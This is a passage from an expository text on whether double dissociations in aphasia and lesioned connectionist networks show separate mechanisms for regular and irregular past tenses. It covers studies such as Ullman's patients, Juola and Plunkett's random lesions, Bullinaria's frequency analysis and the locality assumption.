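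According to the dual-mechanism theory, whose best-known advocate is the psychologist Steven Pinker, both suppositions are right. A mental rule adds *-ed*, and a separate associative memory stores the irregular forms. These would be modules in a fairly strong sense, because they would differ in how they work as well as in what they do.

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a single network that learned both regular and irregular past tenses. McClelland and Patterson later argued that the evidence from development, normal use and brain damage favoured a single system of this sort. Westermann and Jones (2021) explain in *Origins of Dissociations in the English Past Tense* that the past tense mattered to so many people because it is a small, well-defined system of rules and exceptions. It could help settle whether rule-like behaviour requires a rule in the mind. Pinker compared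 it to the fruit fly in genetics.

Evidence from patients seemed to settle the question in Pinker's favour. In 1997 Michael Ullman and colleagues described two people with aphasia. FCL's speech was non-fluent, with few function words and endings, while JLU spoke fluently.

| Patient | Main damage | Regular past tenses correct | Irregular past tenses correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCL | Left frontal lobe | 20% | 69% |
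| JLU | Left temporal and parietal lobes | 85% or 90% (accounts differ) | 63% |

Ullman concluded that the rule depends on frontal areas and the stored forms on areas further back. The scores form a crossover, but only narrowly, because FCL beat JLU on irregular verbs by six points, which is one verb on a list of 16. If each list had 16 to 20 verbs, JLU's two scores differ by only one and a half to two standard errors, while FCL's differ by more than three.

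Better evidence comes from a group of 20 people with aphasia. Those with non-fluent speech and frontal damage were consistently worse at producing, reading and judging regular past tenses, while those with fluent speech and damage further back were consistently worse at irregular ones. A single-mechanism theorist therefore has to explain a recurring pattern as well as two unusual people.

### Damage to sound and damage to meaning

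Joanisse and Seidenberg (1999), in *Impairments in verb morphology after brain injury*, offered such an explanation. Their network has units for a verb's sound and units for its meaning, and both contribute to every past tense it produces. The sound of *take* is a poor guide to *took*, since *bake* becomes *baked*. To produce *took*, the network therefore needs the meaning units to identify the verb. A made-up verb such as *wug* has no meaning, so the network can only use its sound.

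Damage to the meaning units impaired irregular past tenses more than regular or novel ones, while damage to the sound units impaired novel ones most. The clearest contrast in the model is therefore between irregular and novel verbs, which does not quite match the contrast between FCL and JLU. FCL had trouble with familiar regular verbs, but in the model the meaning of a familiar verb can still help somewhat when the sound units are damaged.

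Supporters of the model can add that regular past tenses are often harder to pronounce, because *-ed* tends to put several consonants together at the end of a word, as in *walked*. In one group of ten non-fluent patients, the disadvantage for regular verbs disappeared once the lists of regular and irregular verbs were equally complex in sound. In the group of 20 described above, however, the opposite deficits remained after the researchers accounted for complexity. Pronunciation may therefore explain some patients' difficulties with regular verbs, but probably not everyone's.

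A lesion can damage sound and spare meaning only because the network represents them in different units, so one could object that it has two components after all. The Cambridge University Press textbook *An Introduction to Language and Linguistics* acknowledges that the model has distinct representations and pathways, but still calls it a single mechanism because they all work in the same way and all help to produce both regular and irregular forms. Joanisse later described the theory similarly, as one type of processing spread over several brain regions.

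So the two sides agree that FCL and JLU lost different things, but disagree about what those things do in a healthy person. The double dissociation can't settle the disagreement.

Pinker and Ullman took the objection further, arguing that Joanisse and Seidenberg's meaning layer, with one unit per verb, looks more like a list of words than a representation of what the words mean. The dual-mechanism theory says irregular verbs depend on something close to such a list. This is a fair complaint about the meaning units, but the network still has no rule, and the layer has units for regular verbs like *walked* as well as irregular ones like *took*.

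A later model, based on the discriminative lexicon, a theory of word processing, avoids the problem. It represents a verb's meaning as a long series of numbers derived from the verb's use in a large collection of texts. Irregular verbs have more close neighbours in meaning than regular verbs do, so damage to meaning makes them easier to confuse. The model's lesions destroy patches of neighbouring units, which is closer to a stroke than removing scattered units. The model reproduced the main findings from patients, including how much they vary, without needing heavier damage to meaning than to sound. The irregular deficit therefore doesn't require a word list, but this model too has separate networks for sound and meaning.

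A more serious difficulty is that Joanisse and Seidenberg's account ties irregular verbs to meaning. If it is right, people who have lost much of their knowledge of meaning should have trouble with irregular past tenses, and those who have such trouble should have lost some knowledge of meaning. The two problems often occur together, but at least one patient inflected irregular verbs poorly despite intact knowledge of meaning, and others could still inflect them despite damaged knowledge of meaning.

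This is another double dissociation, this time between irregular inflection and meaning. Theorists who think that FCL and JLU reveal little about separate mechanisms can't dismiss it on principle unless they also stop using patients as evidence against the dual-mechanism theory. It counts against this particular model, much as KF's case counted against the old model of memory, because the model predicts that the two deficits occur together.

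### Networks that learned different things

Changing what the network learns can also produce opposite deficits. Krauska and Feldman (2022), in *Modeling the regular/irregular dissociation in non-fluent aphasia in a recurrent neural network*, used a more modern network, an encoder-decoder. One part reads the sounds of a verb in sequence, and the other produces the sounds of its past tense. The network has no separate units for meaning and no route reserved for regular or irregular verbs.

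The researchers trained the network on 3,232 English verbs, 141 of them irregular, and varied how often the irregular ones appeared. They then set between 5% and 100% of the weights to zero, five times at each level, and tested the network on 80 regular and 80 irregular verbs from the training set.

| Share of irregular verbs in training | What the network did better after damage |
|---|---|
| 4.6% (every verb appears once) | Regular verbs, consistently |
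| 26% (verbs appear as often as in English) | Regular verbs, in most cases |
| 95% | Irregular verbs, at nearly every level of damage |

In a second version, the network spent more of its training on the verbs it was currently predicting worst. When it was trained on the English-like mixture and then damaged, it did about equally well on both kinds of verb.

Krauska and Feldman present this as a single-mechanism account of non-fluent aphasia, but it doesn't explain FCL and JLU. The opposite deficits appeared in networks that were trained very differently, and no English speaker hears irregular verbs 95% of the time. The network with realistic training never came near FCL's scores. Krauska and Feldman acknowledge that their results don't match FCL's and that they have not yet modelled fluent aphasia.

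They suggest that FCL may be an outlier. They plot the scores of 66 people with non-fluent aphasia, who between them spoke seven languages. The best-fitting line predicts that someone who gets 20% of regular verbs right will get about 31% of irregular ones right, whereas FCL got 69%.

If non-fluent aphasia destroyed a mental rule, it should impair regular verbs in every language that has them. But 13 German speakers with this kind of aphasia made errors on 9% of regular participles and 33% of irregular ones, and 12 Dutch speakers made errors on 5% and 21%. None of the 25 had a selective problem with regular verbs. Krauska and Feldman think the frequencies of the two kinds of verb in each language could produce such differences, but they have not yet trained networks on German or Dutch to test this.

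In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan gave one network two different handicaps from the start of its training. This imitates a child with a developmental disorder more closely than an adult with a stroke. Some researchers had reported that regular forms were relatively spared in children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, and irregular forms in children with specific language impairment.

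In one condition, McClelland and Lupyan removed 80% of the connections before training. In the other, they left the network intact but erased the *-ed* ending from the correct answer 60% of the time, to imitate a child who often fails to hear it because it is a very slight sound in words like *liked* and *loved*.

| Condition | Regular verbs correct | Irregular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| No handicap | 100% | 100% |
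| 80% of connections missing | 75% | 22% |
| Ending missed 60% of the time | 38% | 97% |

This is a large crossover in a network that makes no errors on either kind of verb when undamaged. Irregular verbs depend on the network responding to particular combinations of sounds, which a network with few connections does badly. Erasing the endings hardly affects irregular verbs, since most of them have no such ending.

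The second handicap is in the training input, not the network. The ending was present 40% of the time in training, and the network produced it for 38% of regular verbs, so it learned roughly what its training contained. McClelland and Lupyan say that they would not defend the details as a model of real children, whose poor hearing of speech sounds would also affect some irregular verbs. But the example shows that one of the two "sites" behind a double dissociation may lie outside the system that the investigator wants to divide into parts. In a related proposal about real children, Joanisse explains specific language impairment as a problem with perceiving and processing speech.

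### A thousand lesions of equal size

In all these models, the deficits have a systematic cause. Patrick Juola and Kim Plunkett wanted to know what would happen without one. They trained a network that represents only the sounds of words, so a lesion can't separate sound from meaning. It has 130 input units, 200 hidden units and 160 output units. Of the input units, 128 represent the sounds of a word, and the other two specify whether to produce the plural of a noun or the past tense of a verb. The training words were 2,280 nouns and 946 verbs of one syllable.

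Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *The Rise and Fall of English Inflectional Morphology*, first measured the average effect of damage. They took five trained networks and made four randomly lesioned versions of each at 18 levels of severity, for a total of 360 damaged networks. On average, regular words survived better than irregular ones, which is a single dissociation, and nouns survived better than verbs.

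*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* then examines the variation around the average. One of the five trained networks was given 1,065 random lesions, each of which removed 3% of its connections. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, that is about 1,740 of 58,000 connections. The lesions differed only in which connections they removed.

Juola and Plunkett expressed each score as a percentage of the network's score before damage. The scores for each class of word formed something like a bell curve, with most lesions causing moderate impairment and a few causing very little or a great deal. Some lesions barely affected irregular nouns but severely impaired regular verbs, and others did the reverse. Such opposite pairs were easy to find for almost any two classes of word. Plaut had also found equally severe lesions with opposite effects, but in a network whose pathways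 had different functions.

A few scores rose above 100%, because damage sometimes corrected a word that the network had got wrong. Juola and Plunkett also damaged the network at a point in training when it was least accurate, because they expected it to be most sensitive to damage then. A better-trained network might vary less.

### How much variation should one expect?

Before the damage, the network inflected only 20 of its 26 irregular nouns correctly, so losing one lowers the score by 5 percentage points. It inflected about 800 regular verbs correctly, and losing one of those lowers the score by about an eighth of a point. Scores for irregular nouns will therefore vary more from lesion to lesion, even if a lesion is equally likely to destroy any word.

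A rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose that each word the network knew has a 70% chance of surviving a lesion, independently of the others. If a class has n such words, the standard deviation of its score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

For irregular nouns, this is √(0.21 / 20) = 0.102, or 10.2 points. In 1,065 draws from a bell curve, the most extreme value on each side typically lies about 3.25 standard deviations from the mean. The 70% is invented, and the rest follows from the number of words. (For irregular nouns, the extremes come from the exact probabilities, because a bell curve would run past 100%.)

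| Class of word | Known before damage | Standard deviation, in points | Most extreme scores expected in 1,065 lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular nouns | 20 | 10.2 | 35%, and 95% or 100% |
| Irregular verbs | about 110 | 4.4 | 56% and 84% |
| Regular verbs | about 800 | 1.6 | 65% and 75% |
| Regular nouns | about 2,230 | 1.0 | 67% and 73% |

Someone who searched these imaginary lesions would find one that spared 35% of irregular nouns and another that spared 95%, while both spared about 70% of regular verbs. Together they look like a dramatic double dissociation, though every word had the same chance of surviving both lesions.

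They would do badly on Shallice's crossover test, however, because their scores on regular verbs would be almost the same. One might be ahead by a point or two in the right direction, but such a small difference would mean little. Requiring a crossover with a clear margin on both tasks therefore filters out most chance results of this kind, provided one of the two classes is large.

The calculation also shows that the small number of irregular nouns can't fully explain Juola and Plunkett's results. If regular verbs survived independently of one another, all 1,065 lesions should leave them within about 5 points of the average. But some lesions impaired them slightly and others severely. A lesion must therefore tend to destroy or spare many regular verbs together, presumably because they share weights. For instance, cutting connections that help to produce *-ed* could harm hundreds of verbs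 at once.

The word "chance" is therefore slightly misleading. Chance determines which connections a lesion cuts, but cutting those particular connections may always harm regular verbs more than irregular nouns. Juola and Plunkett did not report whether the lesions at one extreme had connections in common. If those lesions did, the network would have a fine-grained version of graded specialisation, scattered through its weights and not visible in a diagram of its layers.

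Juola and Plunkett argue that opposite deficits would appear at the extremes for any division of the words, however meaningless. As a baseline, they also divided the words in their 360 damaged networks by whether the symbol for the first sound came from the first or second half of the alphabet, and by whether that symbol's computer code was odd or even. Words with odd and even codes survived equally well, but words from the first half of the alphabet survived significantly better than those from the second. This difference was more marked, by their statistical test, than the one between nouns and verbs (F = 67 against 37, where F compares a difference with the random variation around it).

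The difference between nouns and verbs is an average over many lesions, so a single unlucky lesion can't explain it. Juola and Plunkett suspected that rare words, which are easily lost, were unevenly spread between nouns and verbs. When they took word frequency into account, the difference disappeared, but the advantage of regular words remained.

### Where chance runs out

Juola and Plunkett had trouble finding strong opposite deficits for only one pair of classes, regular and irregular verbs, the pair that started the debate. Their plot of these scores is almost empty in the corner where performance is good on irregular verbs and very poor on regular ones. Some lesions left the network clearly better at irregular verbs, but there were no extreme cases like FCL's.

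The table suggests why. Both classes of verb are fairly large, so their scores vary less from word to word, and the average lesion favours regular verbs. Chance would have to outweigh that average effect to produce any advantage for irregular verbs. In a different network, trained on German participles, none of 4,000 random lesions impaired regular verbs while sparing irregular ones. Krauska and Feldman also found that lesions of the same network tended to give similar scores.

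In *Stochastic approaches to understanding dissociations in inflectional morphology*, Plunkett and Bandelow (2006) predicted that accidental double dissociations between regular and irregular inflection would be extremely rare, but much more likely when the researcher tests only a few words.

Suppose that 1,000 patients can each still inflect 70% of regular verbs and 70% of irregular verbs, and that each takes a test with 20 of each kind. The difference between a patient's two scores has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.21 / 20), or 14.5 points. About 30 patients will score at least 30 points higher on regular verbs than on irregular ones, and about 30 will show the reverse. The most lopsided patient on each side will have a gap of about 45 points, close to FCL's 49. Both scores vary a lot between patients, so many pairs of these patients will also show a clear crossover.

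If researchers write up only the 60 striking patients, journal readers will see two groups with large and opposite deficits. They won't see the other 940, whose scores would show that the 60 are the ends of one bell curve. This can happen without any dishonesty. Juola and Plunkett imagine a neurologist in an emergency ward. Most people there with head injuries have no interesting combination of symptoms, and the neurologist writes articles about the few who do. Plunkett and Bandelow observe that neuropsychologists rarely report how scores are distributed among patients in general, which readers would need to know to judge the striking cases.

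A second test with new words would identify most of these chance differences. Of the 60 patients, only about two would again have a gap of at least 30 points in the same direction, whereas most patients with a real difference of 40 or 50 points would. Repeating the same words is less informative but does show how much a patient varies from day to day. Four German speakers with aphasia took the same test twice, more than a year apart. They got 32 irregular participles wrong the first time, and only 12 of those wrong again the second time. Two of the four showed no difference between regular and irregular verbs on the first test, but made about three times as many errors on irregular verbs as on regular ones on the second.

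Retesting can't rule out the other kind of accident, in which a lesion happens to destroy connections that matter more for one class of word. A patient with such a lesion has a real deficit, which will persist with new words. The damaged copies of Juola and Plunkett's network have deficits of this kind, since each copy gives the same answers every time. As with Plaut's network, researchers need to look at other cases of damage in the same place to recognise such an accident.

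In the group of 20, people with frontal damage were consistently worse at the past tense of regular English verbs, and people with damage further back were consistently worse at irregular ones. Random lesions of a single mechanism would not produce this pattern. Chance may well have exaggerated the contrast between FCL and JLU, but the group difference needs a systematic explanation, whether that is a rule for regular verbs and a memory for irregular ones, or a network that depends on both sound and meaning.

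## The objection that small size and confounded items produce the effect

Juola and Plunkett's random lesions produced opposite deficits for almost any two classes of word, but not for regular and irregular verbs. A few years earlier, in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) had begun to develop an argument that predicts this exception. The argument is that damage to a large distributed network impairs irregular items before regular ones, and that the opposite deficit appears only in networks so small that single units matter. Bullinaria later added that some modellers had mistaken an effect of training frequency for an effect of regularity.

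If the argument is right, lesioned networks do much less to undermine the traditional inference. Damage to a single network could explain KT's loss of irregular words but not WB's loss of non-words, so WB's deficit would still be evidence for a separate component.

### Networks in which one unit matters

The earliest simulations, by Charles Wood in 1978 and Giuseppe Sartori in 1988, used tiny networks. Shallice objected that single units mattered too much in them and that the networks had learned a few associations rather than separate tasks. Bullinaria concludes that the units were acting as modules, in the loose sense of separable components with their own functions. An investigator who inferred separate components from Wood's results would therefore have been right, although each component was a single unit.

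To see what would happen with two proper tasks, Bullinaria and Chater trained a network with 8 input units, 16 hidden units and 8 output units to copy a string of eight 0s and 1s. The exceptions were strings that began with 0000 or 1111, for which the network had to flip each of the last three digits, so that 11110110 became 11110001. This gives 224 strings that follow the rule and 32 exceptions, each of which appeared twice in every pass through the training set. The table shows the strongest dissociations they found in a typical network.

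| Damage | Errors on rule items | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling all weights by the same factor | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Scaling each weight by a random factor | 37.1% | 100.0% |
| Noise on weights | 21.4% | 84.4% |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing a different hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Cutting one connection from input to hidden units | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Cutting a different connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

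The last two rows form a large crossover. One lesion destroys half the exceptions and one rule item, while the other destroys 93 rule items and no exceptions. But each lesion removes only one connection, which is the situation Shallice had objected to. Having about twice as many hidden units as the task requires was not enough to make the network distributed.

Removing many units at random doesn't avoid the problem. If most units hardly affect the output and a few affect it greatly, the deficit depends on whether the lesion happens to include one of those few. Bullinaria and Chater thought that such units need not have any identifiable function. However, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone later found that some units in a network of this size encoded the exceptions (*Functional localization and double dissociations*, 2005).

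Bullinaria and Chater also found that a standard significance test is unreliable here. They compared errors on the two kinds of item in 10,000 cases where the weights were random, so the network had learned nothing. If the test were reliable, about 10 cases would have shown a difference significant at the 0.001 level, but 293 did. This is probably because the test is valid only if errors on different items are independent, and in a network one weight affects many items. With a different task, lesions produced far fewer significant differences than the test predicted. A small p-value for one damaged network is therefore poor evidence that the damage hit something specialised.

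In 1995 they reported simulations with larger networks. According to Bullinaria's summary, the apparent double dissociations always became single dissociations as the networks became more distributed. The regular items survived longer whether the researchers removed hidden units, cut connections, scaled the weights or added noise to them. The result was the same when they replaced the 32 exceptions, which followed a small rule of their own, with 16 random items.

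### Why early items survive longest

Bullinaria and Chater's explanation is that the items a network learns first are the last to fail. This follows fairly directly from how training works. Take an output unit that should be on for some item, and let S be the sum that reaches it and a = sigmoid(S) its activation. Gradient descent on the squared error raises S at a rate proportional to (1 − a) × a(1 − a), where the first factor is the remaining error and the second is the slope of the sigmoid. Once a is close to 1, the difference 1 − a is roughly e⁻ˢ, so

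dS/dt ≈ k e⁻²ˢ, which gives S ≈ ½ ln(2kt)

Here t is the amount of training, and k measures how strongly training on the whole set pushes this sum in the right direction. Frequent items have a larger k because the network trains on them more often. Regular items have a larger k because training on other items pushes their sums the same way. (Treating k as constant is a simplification.)

An item whose k is 20 times larger reaches any given sum in a twentieth of the time, and its sum keeps a permanent lead of ½ ln 20, or about 1.5. Suppose training stops when an irregular item's sum is 4.0 and a regular item's is 5.5, and an output counts as correct if the sum is above 2.2. In a large distributed network, removing a share q of the connections that feed the output unit leaves a sum of about (1 − q)S. The irregular item fails when the lesion removes 45% of the connections, since 0.55 × 4.0 =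 2.2. The regular item stays correct until the lesion removes 60%.

Noise on the weights shifts the sums up or down at random instead of shrinking them, but the items closest to the threshold still tend to cross it first.

Bullinaria demonstrated the pattern in his network with 100 hidden units. It learned 200 regular items, whose outputs were the input digits rearranged in a fixed order, and 20 irregular items with random outputs. Half of each kind appeared 20 times as often as the other half. The average sums moved further from the threshold throughout training. They were further from it for frequent items than for rare ones, and for regular items than for irregular ones of the same frequency. As he cut more connections, the sums moved back towards zero, and the items whose sums had been furthest from the threshold tended to fail last.

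The same reasoning explains the errors that people with surface dyslexia make. When damage weakens the correct vowel in *pint*, its closest competitor is the regular one, so a damaged reading network usually pronounces the word to rhyme with *mint*. Bullinaria's reading model made mostly errors of this kind. No amount of general damage made it behave like WB, because non-words follow the regular pattern.

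### Measuring how much depends on one unit

The argument applies only if each contribution to an output is small. Bullinaria proposes a way to check this, by comparing each contribution with the total:

C = cᵢⱼ / Σₖ cᵢₖ, where cᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ aⱼ

For a particular item, C is the input that output unit i receives from hidden unit j, divided by the total input to that output unit. Removing unit j changes a total of S to (1 − C)S. With C = 0.02, a total of 5 falls to 4.9, and the network must lose many such units before it makes an error.

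C can exceed 1 because positive and negative contributions can largely cancel out. If one hidden unit contributes 8 and the others together contribute −3, the total is 5 and C is 1.6. Removing that unit leaves −3, and the output falls from 0.99 to 0.05. Removing a unit reverses the sign of the total whenever its C is above 1. A smaller C can also lead to an error. When the total is 5, removing a unit with C above 0.56 lowers the output below 0.9.

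Bullinaria calculated 10,000 of these ratios for each of two networks, one with 30 hidden units and one with 100. He used outputs for frequent regular items, which are the hardest to damage. In the smaller network, many contributions were much larger than their totals, so removing one unit could change the output drastically. In the larger network, very few ratios were above 1. The proportion of large ratios continued to fall slowly as he added hidden units, and he concluded that a modeller may need tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

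For researchers who can't train such large networks, he suggests scaling all the weights down evenly. In a large distributed network, random removal shrinks every sum by about the same factor, and scaling does this exactly, even in a small network. But scaling a given network by a given factor always has the same effect, so it can't show how much deficits vary from lesion to lesion, which is part of the dispute.

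A more serious problem is that random lesions of a large network could fail to reveal real modules. Bullinaria and Chater imagined a network that had learned arithmetic, with 100 units for long multiplication, 100 for long division and 200 others. A lesion that removes 10 of the 400 units at random has about a 5% chance of missing all the multiplication units. If it removes 40, the chance is about one in 200,000. Almost every lesion large enough to matter would damage both modules, so the investigator would see no double dissociation.

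So the disappearance of double dissociations in large networks shows that scattered damage rarely affects one specialised part alone, not that the networks have no such parts. A stroke destroys neighbouring cells, and Bullinaria and Chater point out that selective damage becomes much more likely if the brain keeps cells with the same function together. They gave this as one reason networks of that time might be unreliable models of brain damage.

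### Frequent irregular verbs

Virginia Marchman's 1993 model of the past tense seemed to contradict the argument. It had 45 input units for the sound of a verb, 45 hidden units, and 60 output units for the sound of its past tense. After damage, the network performed increasingly poorly on regular verbs, while irregular verbs were "relatively impervious to damage".

Bullinaria attributes this to frequency. Marchman had presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones, which seems reasonable because irregular verbs are more common in English. But frequency and regularity both speed up learning, and in the derivation above a large enough difference in frequency can outweigh a difference in regularity. In Bullinaria's network with four kinds of item, a ratio of 20 was enough for the network to learn frequent irregular items before rare regular ones, and the rare regular items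 were more vulnerable to damage. He complains that Marchman repeatedly called this frequency effect a regularity effect.

Bullinaria tested this explanation in his own network, which differed from Marchman's in other ways. He notes in *Connectionist Dissociations, Confounding Factors and Modularity* that Marchman retrained her network after damaging it and that it had close to the minimum number of hidden units. Either of these could have changed which verbs it lost.

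Krauska and Feldman's later results with real English verbs fit the explanation well. In their English-like condition, which mostly favoured regular verbs, the average irregular verb appeared roughly 8 times as often as the average regular one. The ratio was roughly 400 in the condition that favoured irregular verbs.

A frequency effect can still be relevant to patients, who also hear irregular verbs more often. In *The Role of Frequency in Modeling Double Dissociations*, Gonnerman, Harm and Andersen argued that Bullinaria and Chater's 1995 simulations had found no double dissociation in large networks because the training items lacked the frequencies of a natural language. They repeated the simulations with frequencies taken from the English past tense, in networks with 100 and 600 hidden units. Opposite deficits appeared even in the larger networks, although exceptions survived better than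 rule items in relatively few cases.

The one-page report by Gonnerman and colleagues doesn't give the number of lesions or the size of the differences. One of the two deficits was rare, so its few cases may be the kind of chance extremes that Juola and Plunkett described. Gonnerman and colleagues see the rarity as realistic, because patients with that deficit are rare too.

A neuropsychologist can test the frequency explanation by comparing regular and irregular verbs of equal frequency. In Bullinaria's network, regular items always had the advantage when frequency was matched. A patient who does much worse on the regular verbs in this comparison has a deficit that frequency can't explain.

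### A crossover in a distributed network

Bullinaria then found an exception to his conclusion. He trained networks with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, and varied how often the irregular items appeared relative to the regular ones over five orders of magnitude. For each network he recorded the largest performance gap between the two kinds of item, in each direction, as damage increased. Damaged networks mainly lost irregular items when the frequency ratio was low and regular items when it was high. At a ratio of about 30, the same network could show a large gap in either direction. Mild damage mostly impaired regular items, and more severe damage mostly impaired irregular ones.

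So far this is only a resource artefact, since the less damaged copy does better on both kinds of item. But Bullinaria unexpectedly found that removing hidden units and cutting connections reduced the two scores at different relative rates. The invented figures below show how this can produce a crossover.

| Damage | Regular items correct | Irregular items correct |
|---|---|---|
| A few units removed | 50% | 90% |
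| Many units removed | 25% | 5% |
| A few connections cut | 70% | 85% |
| Many connections cut | 60% | 30% |

Within each kind of damage, the milder lesion leaves higher scores on both kinds of item. The crossover appears between the first and last rows. The network that lost a few units does better on irregular items (90% against 30%) but worse on regular items (50% against 60%) than the network that lost many connections. Bullinaria obtained such a crossover, with strong dissociations in both directions, in a network with no separate pathways and no part reserved for either kind of item.

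This is compatible with the proof about single resources, because the proof requires a single scale for how much of the resource each damaged system has left. Removing units and cutting connections apparently can't be placed on one scale. Bullinaria doesn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that removing a hidden unit leaves the activations of the other hidden units unchanged, whereas cutting connections into the hidden layer distorts them.

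The result occurs only when frequency compensates almost exactly for irregularity and the two networks have different kinds of damage at suitable severities. The ratio of 30 has no general significance because it depends on how regular the items are, and real words vary much more in regularity and frequency than these artificial ones.

Which kind of item a damaged network loses also depends on how the modeller converts real word frequencies into training frequencies. Some early reading models used the logarithm of a word's frequency, while later, more successful ones used the frequency itself. If one word occurs 10 times in a collection of texts and another occurs 10,000 times, the ratio of their training frequencies is 1,000 with raw frequencies but only 4 with base-10 logarithms. The first ratio is above 30 and the second is below it, so this choice alone could reverse the result.

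Thomas (2004), in *The State of Connectionist Modelling in 2004*, remarks that a model which fits human behaviour with 22 hidden units but not with 21 is very probably useless. Much the same could be said of a model that works only when the frequency ratio is about 30. But Thomas is criticising settings that have little empirical justification, and researchers can measure word frequencies. Bullinaria suggests checking a model's frequencies against people's reaction times and the ages at which they learn words before damaging the model.

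Language change may also bring languages near the required balance. Children often regularise rare irregular forms, and over generations such forms tend to become regular or disappear. Mary Hare and Jeffrey Elman modelled this process in 1995. According to the abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, their networks simulated the change from the complex past-tense system of Old English towards the modern one, which has a single dominant regular pattern and a few irregular forms. This process would tend to remove verbs whose frequency is too low to make up for their irregularity, leaving mostly those that people use often enough to learn. It sets no upper limit on frequency, though, so a verb like *go* may be far more frequent than the balance requires.

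Bullinaria therefore thinks that language has a built-in confound, and that researchers must decide for each pair of patients whether it explains their dissociation. In his earlier paper, he concludes that if the items a patient has lost are both regular and rare, the loss is no better evidence for a module that handles regular words than for one that handles rare words.

In the network with four kinds of item, relearning after damage would help the frequent irregular items recover faster than the rare regular ones. This could strengthen a deficit for regular items and weaken or reverse a deficit for irregular ones. Two patients with the same injury might then appear to have opposite deficits if researchers tested one several months after the other.

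### Applying the objection to the reading model

Plaut and Shallice's network has only 10 hidden units and 10 clean-up units between letters and meaning, so its opposite deficits may also be an artefact of size. Bullinaria doesn't raise this objection, but his contribution ratio gives good reason to consider it.

The random choice of which connections to cut can't explain the deficits. After 70% of the connections from meaning to clean-up units were cut, the network's reading accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for abstract words than for concrete ones, averaged over 50 lesions. If words failed independently, the standard deviation of this gap across lesions would be about 15 points, so the standard error of the average would be about 2. Even if shared weights doubled that standard deviation, the average gap would be more than three standard errors from zero.

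However, all 50 lesions were made to the same trained network. If training happened to make one of its 10 clean-up units especially important for concrete words, this would affect the average too, much as an accident of training produced the advantage for food words in Hinton and Shallice's network. Averaging over lesions removes chance differences between lesions, but removing accidents of training requires averaging over separately trained networks.

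The similar effects in Plaut and Shallice's second architecture and in the ten flat networks that Malharin and colleagues trained make such an accident less likely, although Malharin and colleagues' measure may exaggerate the deficit for concrete words. Their networks had 2 groups of units, 2 sets of connections and no small clean-up layer, whereas Plaut's network, including the part that pronounces words, had 7 groups and 13 sets. Training several copies of Plaut and Shallice's network with 100 or 1,000 clean-up units would test the objection more directly. If small size is responsible, the advantage for abstract words after clean-up damage should disappear.

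Bullinaria argues in *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems* that attractor networks resist damage by the same principles as simpler ones. This is true of each set of connections, but the rule that early items survive longest doesn't apply to the network as a whole. The rule assumes that damage shrinks every item's summed input by about the same factor. Suppose an output unit with a threshold of 2.2 receives 2 from the first pathway and 4 from the second for word X, and 3 and 2 for word Y. X has the higher total, so it should survive longer if damage weakens both pathways equally. But if a lesion destroys only the second pathway, X fails with 2 while Y survives with 3. If it destroys only the first, X survives with 4 and Y fails with 2.

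Opposite deficits of this kind require two pathways that the two kinds of word depend on to different degrees, and lesions that affect one pathway more than the other. They don't require small layers or an exact balance of frequencies. Bullinaria disagrees with Plaut only over the word "module", and would prefer modellers to avoid it and describe what their networks do.

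## What counts as a module: units, pathways and subspaces

Bullinaria concedes that neither of the two pathways in Plaut's reading network is a module "in the conventional sense". Each would qualify in the looser sense in which a stereo system is modular, because it does something for the words that the other does not.

Bullinaria's advice to stop using the word would not settle the dispute over modules, because people who call a system modular also expect certain things to happen when they damage it. They may expect the intact components to keep working normally, or expect each component to consist of particular, removable units. A system can meet only one of these expectations, so the same lesion results can be evidence for modularity in one sense and against it in another.

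### Whether the effects of damage stay in one place

In 1994 Martha Farah named the "locality assumption" and argued against it. Medler and colleagues describe it as the view that the mind consists of subsystems with little influence on one another, so that damage to one does not disrupt processing in the rest. Someone who makes this assumption can use a patient's deficit to infer fairly directly what the damaged part used to do.

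Farah used three network models to argue against the locality assumption. The first was the model of word meaning built with McClelland, in which destroying visual units also disturbed the intact functional units. The second concerned attention. After damage to one parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, people are slow to notice something on the side opposite the damage if their attention has just been drawn to the other side. A common explanation was that they had lost a component that disengages attention, but the network has no such component. Its two sides compete for attention, and the side weakened by damage takes longer to win. The third model concerned people who cannot knowingly recognise faces but still show indirect signs of recognising them. Farah argued that in all three cases, giving up the assumption leads to a more plausible account of the healthy mind.

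In *Parallel distributed processing challenges the strong modularity hypothesis, not the locality assumption*, Plaut (1994) replied that networks of this kind challenge a strong form of modularity but not locality.

Who is right depends on what it means for an intact part to work normally. Suppose a functional unit has a bias of −2 and normally receives 3 from the visual units and 1 from other functional units. Its total is 2 and its activation is 0.88. If a lesion destroys the visual units, the total falls to −1 and the activation to 0.27. The unit still has the same weights and bias, and applies the same formula to its inputs. All three of Farah's models are compatible with locality if it means only that intact parts keep following the same rules, but they violate it if it means that those parts keep producing the same activity. Strong modularity is hard to defend under either definition,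 at least for Plaut's reading network, because neither pathway is dedicated to one kind of word.

Other commentators also found the terms unclear. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, complained that Farah's argument was not rigorous enough to evaluate, though they did not say she was wrong. Bischof (1997), in *Locality, modularity, and computational neural networks*, observed that Farah and the commentators had often used "locality" and "modularity" interchangeably, and defended a "weak" modularity that distinguishes the two.

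*Local representations without the locality assumption* accepts Farah's argument but denies that it favours distributed networks. A network with a single unit for each word can still violate locality if its word and letter units are connected in both directions, because damage to one group then changes the activity of the other. The commentary adds that many cognitive neuropsychologists had reached the same view of locality without adopting distributed networks. Whether components influence each other is therefore a separate question from whether each item is spread over many units, and evidence that components interact does not show that they lack specialised functions.

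### Removing one unit at a time

Medler and colleagues similarly distinguish Farah's assumption, which is about the connections between regions, from functional localisation, the assumption that regions are specialised for particular tasks. They point out that Farah's models all relied on some specialisation that the modeller had assumed or wired in, such as the separate pools of visual and functional units. They wanted to know whether a network would develop specialised units by itself, and whether a lesion would reveal what those units did.

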